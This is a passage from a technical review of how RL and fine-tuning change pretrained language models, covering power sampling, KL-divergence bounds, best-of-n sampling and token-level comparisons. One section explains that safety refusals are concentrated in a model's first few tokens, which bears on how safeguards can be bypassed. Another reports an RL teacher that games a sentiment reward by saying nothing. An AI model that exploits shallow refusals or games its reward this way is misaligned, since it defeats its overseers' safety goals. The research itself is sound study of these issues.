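On MATH500, power sampling recovered 87 and 86 percent of GRPO's gain for the two Qwen models, while low temperature alone recovered 67 and 54 percent. On HumanEval, power sampling did better than GRPO for all three models, though GRPO training used only mathematics problems. The Phi comparison provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, since GRPO barely improved that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct had also been instruction-tuned, so it was not a pretrained model as this report uses the term.

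These results show that the Qwen models' probabilities already contained much of the information needed to pick out correct answers. But they don't establish that GRPO produced a power distribution, because two very different distributions can have the same accuracy. GRPO's answers were more tightly concentrated among those the original model made most likely, while power sampling's were more spread out.

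It is also doubtful that the sampler reached the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that at high α it behaved much like a search that accepts only more likely text. They also examined *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster method that keeps many partial answers in parallel and had matched or beaten Karan and Du's sampler in 13 of 16 comparisons. Its 64 final answers came from only six distinct beginnings. A simpler procedure, which repeatedly kept and copied the most likely partial answers, scored 70.0 percent on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6 for Power-SMC.

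Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution more closely. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 73.1 to 78.4 percent on MATH500, but the pretrained version collapsed into very short answers. The gains from approximate power sampling are therefore weak evidence that the power distribution itself is a good target.

### Training with and without a task reward

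Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared sharpening with learning from correct answers inside one reinforcement learning framework. They kept the training procedure the same and changed only the reward and the KL term, which gave four set-ups:

- With a task reward for correct answers and no KL term, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal.
- With a task reward and a KL term, the optimum is π₀^α exp(r/β), which is ordinary reward tilting when α = 1.
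- With log-probability as the reward and no KL term, the optimum always gives the likeliest answer.
- With only a KL term measured from π₀^α, the optimum is the power distribution.

All three of their models were already instruction-tuned. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved in a single attempt on three sets of hard competition problems, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Except where noted, the trained models are from the end of the run.

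| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| Task reward, no KL term | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |
| Task reward, KL term (α = 1, β = 0.0001) | 45.3 | 35.8 | 16.0 |
| Log-probability reward, no KL term | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| The same, stopped early | 35.4 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
| Power distribution, α = 1.25 | 35.2 | 28.3 | 15.3 |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 23.0 | 18.4 | 8.3 |
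| Power sampling without training, α = 4 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |

Task rewards gave the best results and did not need early stopping. A weaker task reward, with the KL term and β = 0.01, helped less, with scores of 36.9, 29.3 and 12.1. Training towards a mildly sharpened distribution still achieved half of the pure task reward's gain on AIME 2024 and about four-fifths of it on HMMT, but very little on AIME 2025. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so small differences between scores mean little.

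Stronger sharpening failed because it favours short answers, which have fewer token probabilities to multiply. A ten-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.8 is about 18 times as likely as a 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.95. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the short answer more than 100,000 times as likely. When Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with log-probability as the reward, its score on MATH500 fell from 58.3 to 19.6 percent. With answers of a fixed length, which removed the advantage of stopping early, the final score was 60.0 percent.

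The reward rose steadily during the failed run on the 4B model, so the optimiser was working but the reward was a bad target. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise and fall in accuracy with several rewards based on a model's own confidence or on agreement among its answers. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched the correctness of its answers.

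### Whether the results conflict

The two sets of experiments largely agree on easier problems. In Mittal and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, power sampling reached 65.8 percent on MATH500, while the task reward reached 66.9. On Minerva, another mathematics test, power sampling led by 30.7 to 27.2. The task reward had a larger lead on MATH500 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at 51.5 to 46.3.

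The results appear to conflict on the harder problems, where power sampling did worse than standard sampling. Part of this gap may come from Mittal and colleagues' implementation. At α = 1 the power distribution is the same as the original model's, so power sampling should match standard sampling, but it scored 22.4 percent on AIME 2024 while standard sampling scored 29.5. Raising α to 4 increased power sampling's score to 27.6 percent, so sharpening helped relative to the sampler's own baseline, but the score was still well below the 40.9 percent reached with the task reward.

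A later comparison avoids some of these problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, without SFT first. On MATH500, standard sampling scored 71.1 percent, power sampling 73.5 and the RL-trained model 84.4. On AIME 2024 and 2025, power sampling scored 9.6 and 13.8 percent, while the RL-trained model scored about 23 percent on both.

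Power sampling also had trouble with long answers. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12 to 22 percent, so a better sampler might close some of the gap. But the two models' first choices differed at only about 4 percent of positions, and using the trained model's preferred token at those positions recovered 90.5 percent of the gain on AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. This is easier to explain if reinforcement learning changed which tokens the model preferred at a few important points than if it only made the model more confident.

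Different baselines also help explain why Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit than Karan and Du. Zhang and colleagues' baseline already used a temperature of 0.6, so it included some sharpening. In Karan and Du's results for the Qwen models on MATH500, most of the improvement over standard sampling came from low temperature alone.

Taken literally, the claim that tuning merely sharpens is false for these models, for both tokens and whole answers. It is a fairly good approximation on problems where the starting model already tends to give correct answers a high probability, and a bad one on harder problems. The claim's failure does not mean that reinforcement learning added abilities from nothing, since reward tilting also uses only answers that the reference model could already write.

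All the reinforcement learning in these comparisons used rewards based on checkable answers or the model's own probabilities, not a reward model fitted to human preferences. RLHF can mix the two kinds of reweighting. If labellers favour text that already has a high probability under the reference model, reweighting by reward will include some sharpening.

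## How far training can raise the probability of a rare answer

A reference model can already write some answers that are so rare nobody would ever see them. Training can make such an answer common with surprisingly little KL divergence from the reference model, but it may need an enormous number of samples to find the answer first.

### The smallest divergence that is enough

Take any set of answers to a prompt, such as all the correct ones. Suppose the reference model gives the set a total probability of p, and the tuned policy gives it q. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the divergence between the two models into exact parts:

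KL(π ‖ π₀) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] + q × KL(inside) + (1 − q) × KL(outside)

KL(inside) compares how the two models divide their probability among the answers in the set, and KL(outside) does the same for all other answers. Neither can be negative, so

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

A policy meets this lower bound exactly when it keeps the original relative odds among the answers in the set and among the answers outside it. Reward tilting does this when all answers in the set share one reward and all other answers share another.

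Raising a set's probability from one in a million to one half requires a minimum of about 6.2 nats. The first term contributes 0.5 × ln 500,000 = 6.56 nats, and the second contributes 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.35 nats. The table gives the minimum for other cases, in nats.

| Starting probability | Raised to 1% | To 10% | To 50% | To 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.01 | 0.37 | 2.76 | 5.89 |
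| One in a million | 0.08 | 1.06 | 6.21 | 12.11 |
| One in a billion | 0.15 | 1.75 | 9.67 | 18.33 |

The minimum KL divergence from the pretrained model needed to make a rare answer more likely grows only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity. It depends much more on how often the tuned policy gives the answer, so a policy can raise the probability of an answer from one in a million to one in a hundred, a 10,000-fold increase, with a divergence of less than a tenth of a nat. Lowering a probability from one half to one in a million requires only 0.69 nats, less than the reverse change.

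A moderate difference in reward can make rare answers common. To raise their probability from one in a million to one half, training must multiply their odds by a million, so their reward must exceed that of other answers by β ln 1,000,000, or 13.8β. At β = 0.1, DPO's default, the difference is 1.38 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means that people prefer the rare kind of answer 80 percent of the time.

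A rare answer need not contain any rare tokens. An answer made of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about one in a million. Raising each token's probability to 0.966 raises the answer's to one half. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards seldom makes a rare token the model's first choice. The paper examined the positions where the trained and original models differed most. Under DAPO, a training recipe without a KL penalty, the original model had given the trained model's first choice a probability below 1 percent at only about 5 percent of these positions. Under another recipe, SimpleRL, the share was nearly zero.

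### Why best-of-n sampling raises rare answers less

Best-of-n sampling involves no training. It draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the resulting distribution has a KL divergence from the reference model of at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

Earlier work had treated this expression as the exact value. For n = 1,000 it is 5.9 nats, almost as much as the 6.2 nats in the example above. But best-of-1,000 would return the one-in-a-million answer only about one time in a thousand, even if that answer had the highest reward of all, because one of the thousand draws has to produce it first. The exact probabilities that Beirami and colleagues derive imply that best-of-n cannot make any answer more than n times as likely. Raising the rare answer's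 probability to one half would take about 693,000 draws, with a divergence of up to 12.4 nats.

In the targeted case, half of the policy's answers are 500,000 times as likely as before, and each contributes 13.1 nats to the average that defines the KL divergence. The other half are half as likely as before and each contributes −0.69 nats, so the divergence is 6.2 nats. Best-of-1,000 makes a wide range of ordinary high-scoring answers several hundred times as likely, and nearly all of its divergence comes from them. If every answer except the rare one had the same reward, best-of-1,000 would still raise the rare answer's probability by the same factor, but its divergence would be only 0.006 nats.

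In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested best-of-n up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the original model. Sampling at that n would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to only 6 percent. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement in reward, since a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimise, and note that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

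Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) produced such a change in Mixtral, a pretrained model, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They trained it to play a teacher in a written conversation, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. When the teacher could diverge from the original model by up to 20 nats over the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns. After that, the original model would also have predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time.

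Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking the total number of nats, because 20 nats over a 256-token transcript is less than 0.1 nats per token, which sounds like a tight limit. They also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations (about 10 nats) would contain a teacher who behaved like this. If they are right, the pretrained model's rare outputs include behaviour that is much rarer among people than in the model's outputs.

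### Finding the answer in the first place

The lower bound on divergence says nothing about how training discovers which answers to raise. Reinforcement learning usually learns from the model's own samples, and the chance that 100,000 samples contain no one-in-a-million answer is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.90

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the right answer in each sample, it needs about three million samples for a 95 percent chance of producing it at least once. Until the answer appears, a reward that only marks success or failure does not directly raise its probability. The probability could still rise as a side effect of learning something else.

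Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that better algorithms cannot generally avoid this search. They define a coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the optimal policy π* raises the probability of any answer. In the worst case, any algorithm in their framework needs a number of samples at least proportional to the smaller of this coefficient and exp(R/β), where R is the maximum reward. If π* raises only one answer's probability, from one in a million to one half, the coefficient is 500,000, even though the divergence is only 6.2 nats. Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce the number of answers someone has to score, but not the number the model has to generate.

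### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes how the amount of training needed grows with the length of the answer. In the paper's setting, every answer has N tokens from a vocabulary of k, and each prompt has exactly one correct answer. A checker gives that answer a reward of 1 and all others 0. The model computes numerical features from the prompt and the text so far. Training doesn't change how the model computes these features and adjusts only the final layer, which converts them into token scores.

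The theorem also assumes that some setting of the final layer, with weights of a fixed overall size, scores the correct next token above every alternative by a margin of at least γ whenever the preceding tokens are correct. A perfect model therefore exists, and the theorem concerns how much feedback is needed to find it through training.

An example is on-support if the base model's probability of the correct answer shrinks no faster than polynomially in N, for example as 1/N². It is off-support if the base model does little better than choosing every token at random, which succeeds with probability 1/k^N. This meaning of "support" is close to effective support.

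If the correct answer has a probability of at least α, a version of policy gradient can raise its expected probability to 1 − ε. Policy gradient is the family of algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of answers to check is proportional to

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

This grows polynomially with the length of the answer for on-support examples, but exponentially for off-support examples, where 1/α is about k^N. With k = 10 possible tokens and answers of N = 20 tokens, k^N is 10²⁰, and each additional token multiplies it by ten.

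The barrier concerns average error over all prompts. To reduce that error to ε, training has to succeed on all but a fraction of about ε of the prompts, so the number of checks it needs depends on how well the base model does on the prompts it handles worst. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that if standard pretraining on n correct examples has already reached an error of about 1/(γ²n), getting substantially below that can take exponentially many checks. They also prove nearly matching lower bounds, which show that in the worst case no other algorithm that learns from right-or-wrong rewards does much better, and no other pretraining method removes the barrier with the same number of examples.

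In a synthetic test with 128-token answers and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, the pretrained model gave the correct answer a probability below 10⁻¹² for 4 of 32 groups of prompts. After 4,000 training steps with right-or-wrong rewards, the model had improved on groups with higher starting probabilities but not on those four.

The evidence from a real language model is weaker. On MATH500, the tuned Qwen3-8B gave correct answers more reliably than its pretrained version, but each failed some problems in all 64 attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would still have a 94 percent chance of failing all 64. The sampling settings also removed unlikely tokens, which could have made some correct answers impossible to produce.

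The lower bounds prove only that some collections of problems are this hard, and mathematics and conversation may not be among them. Most real questions have many acceptable answers, and the model's chance of giving one is the sum of their probabilities. Real training also changes a network's internal features, which the theorem holds fixed, so learning on one problem may help with another in ways the theorem does not allow. The conclusion that seems most likely to hold in practice is that right-or-wrong rewards barely help on a problem the model almost never solves, unless progress on other problems makes a solution more likely.

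### Making the search easier

Partial credit can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. In the example of 20 choices with a probability of 0.5 each, guessing the whole answer takes about a million attempts on average. If a checker confirms each choice before the model goes on, the average is 40. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's setting, checking every token replaces the exponential term k^N with N × k. For ten possible tokens and answers of length 20, that is 200 instead of 10²⁰. But they assume that the checker judges every partial answer correctly, and building such a checker may be as hard as solving the problem.

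Partial credit can also help in ordinary RLHF, where the reward model usually scores only the finished answer. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) spread that score over the answer's tokens and obtained a higher reward at almost every level of KL divergence.

Yang and colleagues give a more extreme example. To estimate how often a model does something very rare, they trained a copy to do it more often and corrected for the change. Their targets included tokens that GPT-2 Small would use in fewer than one in ten million outputs, and in some cases only about one in a billion. They rewarded any increase in the token's probability at each position, so training didn't depend on the token appearing. Training used 38,400 samples, and 128 samples from the altered model were then typically enough to estimate the original probability to within a factor of about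 15. Training could therefore make even extremely rare tokens more likely when it had a signal to follow. But Yang and colleagues knew which token they wanted, whereas RLHF has to discover which answers score well.

Training on easier problems first can also help, if what the model learns carries over to harder ones. If this raises the probability of a correct answer to a harder problem from one in a million to one in a thousand, 100,000 samples should contain about 100 correct answers instead of probably none. Making the model begin its answers with a selected short opening can have a similar effect. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested this on four pretrained models. All four started reinforcement learning with higher accuracy on MATH500, and Qwen3-4B needed 100 steps to reach the accuracy that standard training reached in 300.

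Small gains can also accumulate. If each round of training doubles the odds of a one-in-a-million answer, 20 rounds raise its probability to 51 percent. No round moves the policy more than about 0.06 nats from its previous version, but the total divergence from the starting policy is at least 6.2 nats. Many recipes without a KL penalty limit how far the policy drifts from its recent versions, but this doesn't prevent a large change overall.

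Even with repeated rounds, training must first find the rare answer by sampling if every other answer earns zero reward. If each round also needs one success, the 20 rounds take about two million samples, half of them in the first round. Small gains shorten this search when the reward also scores better failed answers above worse ones, because training can then raise the rare answer's probability before sampling it.

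SFT avoids the search because people or another model supply the answers, so it can teach an answer the model would never have found by itself. It also tends to change the model more than reinforcement learning does. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models trained on mathematics and found consistently higher KL divergence from the original model after SFT.

### How large the divergence is in practice

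Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the KL divergence in their RLHF runs was typically below 100 nats. Their KL coefficient was 0.001, so a divergence of 100 nats would have reduced the total reward by only 0.1 points. They thought the KL penalty might be unnecessary.

Divergences of this size leave room for very large changes in probability. If the starting model gives an answer from some set with probability p, a policy that always gives one has a divergence of at least −ln p from that model. A divergence of 50 nats would therefore be enough for a set with a starting probability of about 2 in 10²². This doesn't mean that RLHF makes such rare answers more likely, since much of the measured divergence may come from changes in style and length, or from drift that doesn't affect the reward.

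Bai and colleagues explained the square-root relationship between reward and KL divergence with an approximation for small policy changes, in which reward grows in proportion to the size of the change and KL divergence grows with its square. They tentatively suggested that while this relationship holds, RLHF might only be concentrating the model on part of its existing behaviour, and that a departure from it might indicate new skills.

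The square-root relationship probably can't be used to draw that distinction, because with normally distributed rewards it holds for reward tilting at any KL divergence from the original model. At 50 nats, the average answer would score ten standard deviations above the original mean, and the original model would produce an answer that good less than once in 10²³ samples. The relationship would still hold, even though nobody could in practice find such answers by sampling the original model.

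Later work has found similar curves for other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) took the formula Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning and fitted it to DPO and related methods. In this formula, performance first rises with roughly the square root of the divergence and eventually falls. The formula described win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

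Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the relationship. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2sM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons people have made, and s is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, a larger budget no longer raises the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the size of their largest dataset, this threshold is at most 13.3 nats, and ten times as much data raises it by only 2.3 nats.

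Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, and the relationship explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in true reward. If it also holds for ordinary RLHF, a policy that has moved several tens of nats has probably changed in many ways that could not be shown to be improvements from its preference data. However, their experiments used best-of-n sampling and reward tilting rather than reinforcement learning, which needs more divergence to achieve the same reward.

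## Where pretrained and tuned models differ, token by token

The most direct way to see what training changed is to compare the next-token probabilities of a pretrained model and its tuned version at every position in an answer. The two models agree at most positions, which some researchers took as evidence that tuning is superficial. Later experiments showed that the few positions where they disagree can account for nearly all of the difference in their performance.

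### Measuring the shift

The usual procedure comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, by Lin and colleagues. The tuned model answers a question, always choosing its most likely token. At each position in that answer, the pretrained model receives the question and the answer so far, and computes its own probabilities for the next token. The position is unshifted if the pretrained model also ranks the tuned model's token first, marginal if it ranks that token second or third, and shifted if it ranks it lower. Lin and colleagues also recorded the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position.

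Across 1,000 prompts, the pretrained model ranked 77.7 percent of the tuned model's tokens first and 92.2 percent in its top three. The paper reports that 5 to 7 percent of tokens were shifted in each of three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Of the tuned models, only Llama-2-chat had gone through RLHF. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had received only SFT, so these figures describe tuning in general, not RLHF in particular.

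Most of the shifted tokens concerned style or safety. They included polite openings ("Thank", "Hello"), words that introduce a list or a contrast ("Here", "However"), words that begin a refusal ("sorry", "cannot") and words that begin a closing reminder ("Remember"). Tokens that stated facts seldom shifted. When Llama-2-chat answered a question with "Chihuahua", the pretrained model also ranked that word first, and it did the same for most of the details about the dog's size. The two models also differed less as the answer went on. After about five tokens, the pretrained model ranked the tuned model's choice better than fifth on average, and near the end it gave that choice a probability close to one.

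### Getting an assistant from a prompt

Lin and colleagues took these results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues, who proposed it in *LIMA*, reasoned that if tuning mainly teaches a format, a small set of examples should be enough, so they collected just 1,000 varied prompts for fine-tuning, with answers in a consistent style.

Lin and colleagues dropped the training altogether. Their method, URIAL, puts a fixed text of about 1,000 tokens before the user's question. The text describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three example exchanges. Each example answer addresses the question in a friendly tone, gives detailed points and ends with a summary.

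GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The pretrained Llama-2-70b averaged 3.33 with a plain prompt and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the RLHF-trained version's 4.67. Mistral-7B with URIAL also scored higher than its official tuned version (4.63 to 4.44), but the weaker Llama-2-7b with URIAL scored lower than its own (4.33 to 4.47). Lin and colleagues still thought tuning might be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents that act on their own.

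In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench. Each MT-Bench conversation has a question and a follow-up, and scores run from 1 to 10.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
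| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won on the first answer only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On follow-ups it lost for every model, partly because its examples had no follow-up questions. Adding some raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, but the tuned version scored 7.73.

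Some of URIAL's success also came from the sampling settings. Lin and colleagues always took the most likely token and penalised repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL.

The model also learned more than style from the examples. Zhao and colleagues found six examples that raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.25 to 7.81. They then replaced each answer with the answer to a different question of the same type, so the style still fit but the content was wrong. The score fell to 5.49, lower than with no examples.

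### Why safety training changes mostly the first few tokens

Refusals are the clearest case of a change concentrated in an answer's first words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on 330 harmful requests. The tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B began about 96 percent of their answers with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable". The pretrained versions gave harmful answers to 69 and 85 percent of the requests, but these rates fell to 2 and 1 percent when the researchers supplied "I apologize, but I cannot" as the start of each answer. The pretrained models could already continue a refusal but seldom started one.

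Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely. Qi and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the tuned and pretrained models was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. They suggest a cause in each stage of training. In SFT, the refusals people write begin with the first word, so the model sees no examples of a response that starts to answer and then refuses. In RLHF, the model learns from its own responses, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the reward has little influence on what would follow a different opening.

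Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on gradients, which determine how training adjusts the network. In SFT, the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to one minus the token's current probability, so its size is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01 but only 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99. Once a refusal has begun, the pretrained model already assigns fairly high probability to the rest of it, so the later tokens produce smaller gradients.

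Their theorem covers SFT and DPO at the start of training. If the pretrained model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, however, Lyu and colleagues found that probabilities rose sharply after the opening but stayed well below one. They argue that even 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, because the same thing can be said in many ways. But when ε is 0.5, the bound is too loose to rule anything out. The theorem makes it plausible that later tokens get a weaker signal, but it doesn't show that this signal is negligible in real models.

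### Swapping tokens between two models

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng and colleagues tested how much the shifted tokens matter, not just how many there are, by having one model write an answer and letting another choose some of its tokens. They used the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B and two versions trained with verifiable rewards, one with the SimpleRL recipe and one with DAPO. The trained and pretrained distributions were nearly identical at more than 98 percent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 percent for DAPO.

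At each step, both models computed probabilities for the next token. If the two distributions differed by more than a set threshold, the second model chose the token. Otherwise, the first model did. Meng and colleagues ran the experiment in both directions on competition mathematics problems. The table shows how many substitutions were needed to roughly match the second model's accuracy, excluding those where both models picked the same token.

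| Problems and recipe | RL tokens put into the pretrained model's answers | Accuracy (%) | Pretrained tokens put into the RL model's answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 3.9% (38 tokens) | 8.2 → over 25 | 5.0% (29 tokens) | 25.5 → under 8.3 |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 7.8% (280 tokens) | 8.2 → over 44 | 10.1% (173 tokens) | 44.8 → under 8.5 |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 1.5% (13 tokens) | 5.3 → over 14 | 4.7% (31 tokens) | 12.7 → under 4 |
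| AIME 2025, DAPO | 6.5% (230 tokens) | 5 → over 33 | 9.9% (181 tokens) | 32 → under 4.5 |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of substitutions grew, so no single token was responsible. The pretrained model's substitutes were mostly sensible, and a human reader would often have judged them equivalent to the originals, but they still led the trained model towards wrong answers.

These results support both sides of the dispute. The pretrained model can write nearly all of a correct solution, and it already gave a reasonable probability to most of the tokens it needs from the trained model. But without training, it may be very unlikely to sample the right token at every one of those points. If it gave each of 13 inserted tokens a probability of one third, it would sample all 13 about once in 1.6 million attempts. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, since other tokens can also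 lead to correct answers, and the pretrained model already solved about 5 percent of the AIME 2025 problems per attempt.

The tuned model can also be much smaller than the pretrained one. In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) let a large pretrained model write until the probability of its most likely next token fell below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. A small tuned model then supplied one word, and the large model continued. The small model wrote about 10 percent of the tokens. The table gives average accuracy on 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge.

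| Family (large and small model) | Large pretrained | Small tuned | The two combined | Large tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

This works because a pretrained model's top token tends to have a low probability where tuning would have changed the choice. For Llama-2-70b on school mathematics problems, the top probability was below 0.5 at only 11 percent of positions, but these included more than 80 percent of the shifted positions.

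The combined models scored well above the small tuned models, so much of the ability must have come from the large pretrained ones. In one test, models had to join the last letters of several words. The pretrained Gemma-2-27b solved 6.7 percent of these problems and the tuned 2B model 4.7 percent, but together they solved 86 percent. However, the tests gave instructions without worked examples, which pretrained models handle badly, so some of the improvement probably came from getting the large model to attempt the task properly.

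*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reports a similar result for reasoning. With help from an 8B reasoning model on about 8 percent of tokens, the pretrained Qwen3-0.6B recovered most of the larger model's ability and did better than its own tuned version. The larger model's tokens may have contained parts of the solution, so this result is weaker evidence about what the small model could already do.

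A few inserted words can also make a model's output less varied. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) inserted single words from Llama-3-8B-Instruct into the output of a 70B pretrained model whenever the larger model's next word was uncertain. This narrowed the larger model's range of likely continuations to one typical of tuned models.

### What the token counts leave out

A tuned model's answer can differ greatly from the pretrained model's even when few tokens change, because the comparison always has the pretrained model continue text that the tuned model wrote. Suppose the tuned model begins an answer with "No" where the pretrained model would have begun with "Yes", and after "No" both models would give the same reasons. Only one token in a 100-token answer would have shifted, but the answer would mean the opposite of what the pretrained model would have said. Lin and colleagues point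 out that a pretrained model can write a good answer after the words "Thank you for asking! The". Without such an opening, pretrained models often repeat the question or make up new ones.

The differences therefore shrink along an answer partly because of the method. Each additional token gives the pretrained model more information about what kind of text it is continuing. *The Unlocking Spell* shows that the pretrained model can predict similar tokens when given the tuned model's preceding ones, but not that it would have produced the same answer by itself.

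A single token can determine how an answer ends. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer questions from seven tests. At each position in an answer, they tried the likely alternatives to the chosen token, generated many continuations and recorded the final answers. In one case, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome for the first 33 tokens. At the 34th, nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara, the wrong answer. They found such forks at punctuation marks as well as at obviously important words. Reward tilting should have large effects at forks like these, where one token leads to better answers than another.

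Comparing ranks also misses changes in the rest of the distribution. If a pretrained model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the tuned model gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the same token ranks first in both. The position counts as unshifted, yet the KL divergence is 0.81 nats and two plausible continuations have almost disappeared.

Meng and colleagues found many such cases. At about 30 percent of the positions where the distributions had changed most, the trained and pretrained models still shared a first choice. The trained model's first choice was in the pretrained model's top three at over 80 percent of the most-changed positions for DAPO and over 90 percent for SimpleRL. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, none of these top-three positions would count as shifted, although substitutions at such positions were enough to gain or lose nearly all the benefit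 of training.

Lower-ranked tokens matter when a model samples its answers instead of always taking the most likely token. Zhao and colleagues found that the pretrained Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompted with URIAL, did noticeably worse at temperature 1 without truncation, while the tuned version performed about equally well at every setting they tried. They suggest that sampling lets the pretrained model pick unlikely, low-quality tokens. If so, tuning also makes bad tokens rarer, and comparing only each model's most likely token cannot show this.

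Small changes at each token also add up, so Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking the total divergence. A divergence of 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a 500-token answer.

Finally, these tests mostly compare the models on text written by the tuned model, so they give little information about answers it has stopped giving. For example, if a pretrained model would write one of five stories and its tuned version always writes the first, the test would compare the two models only on that story, where they might agree on every token after the opening sentence.

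### Later tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis

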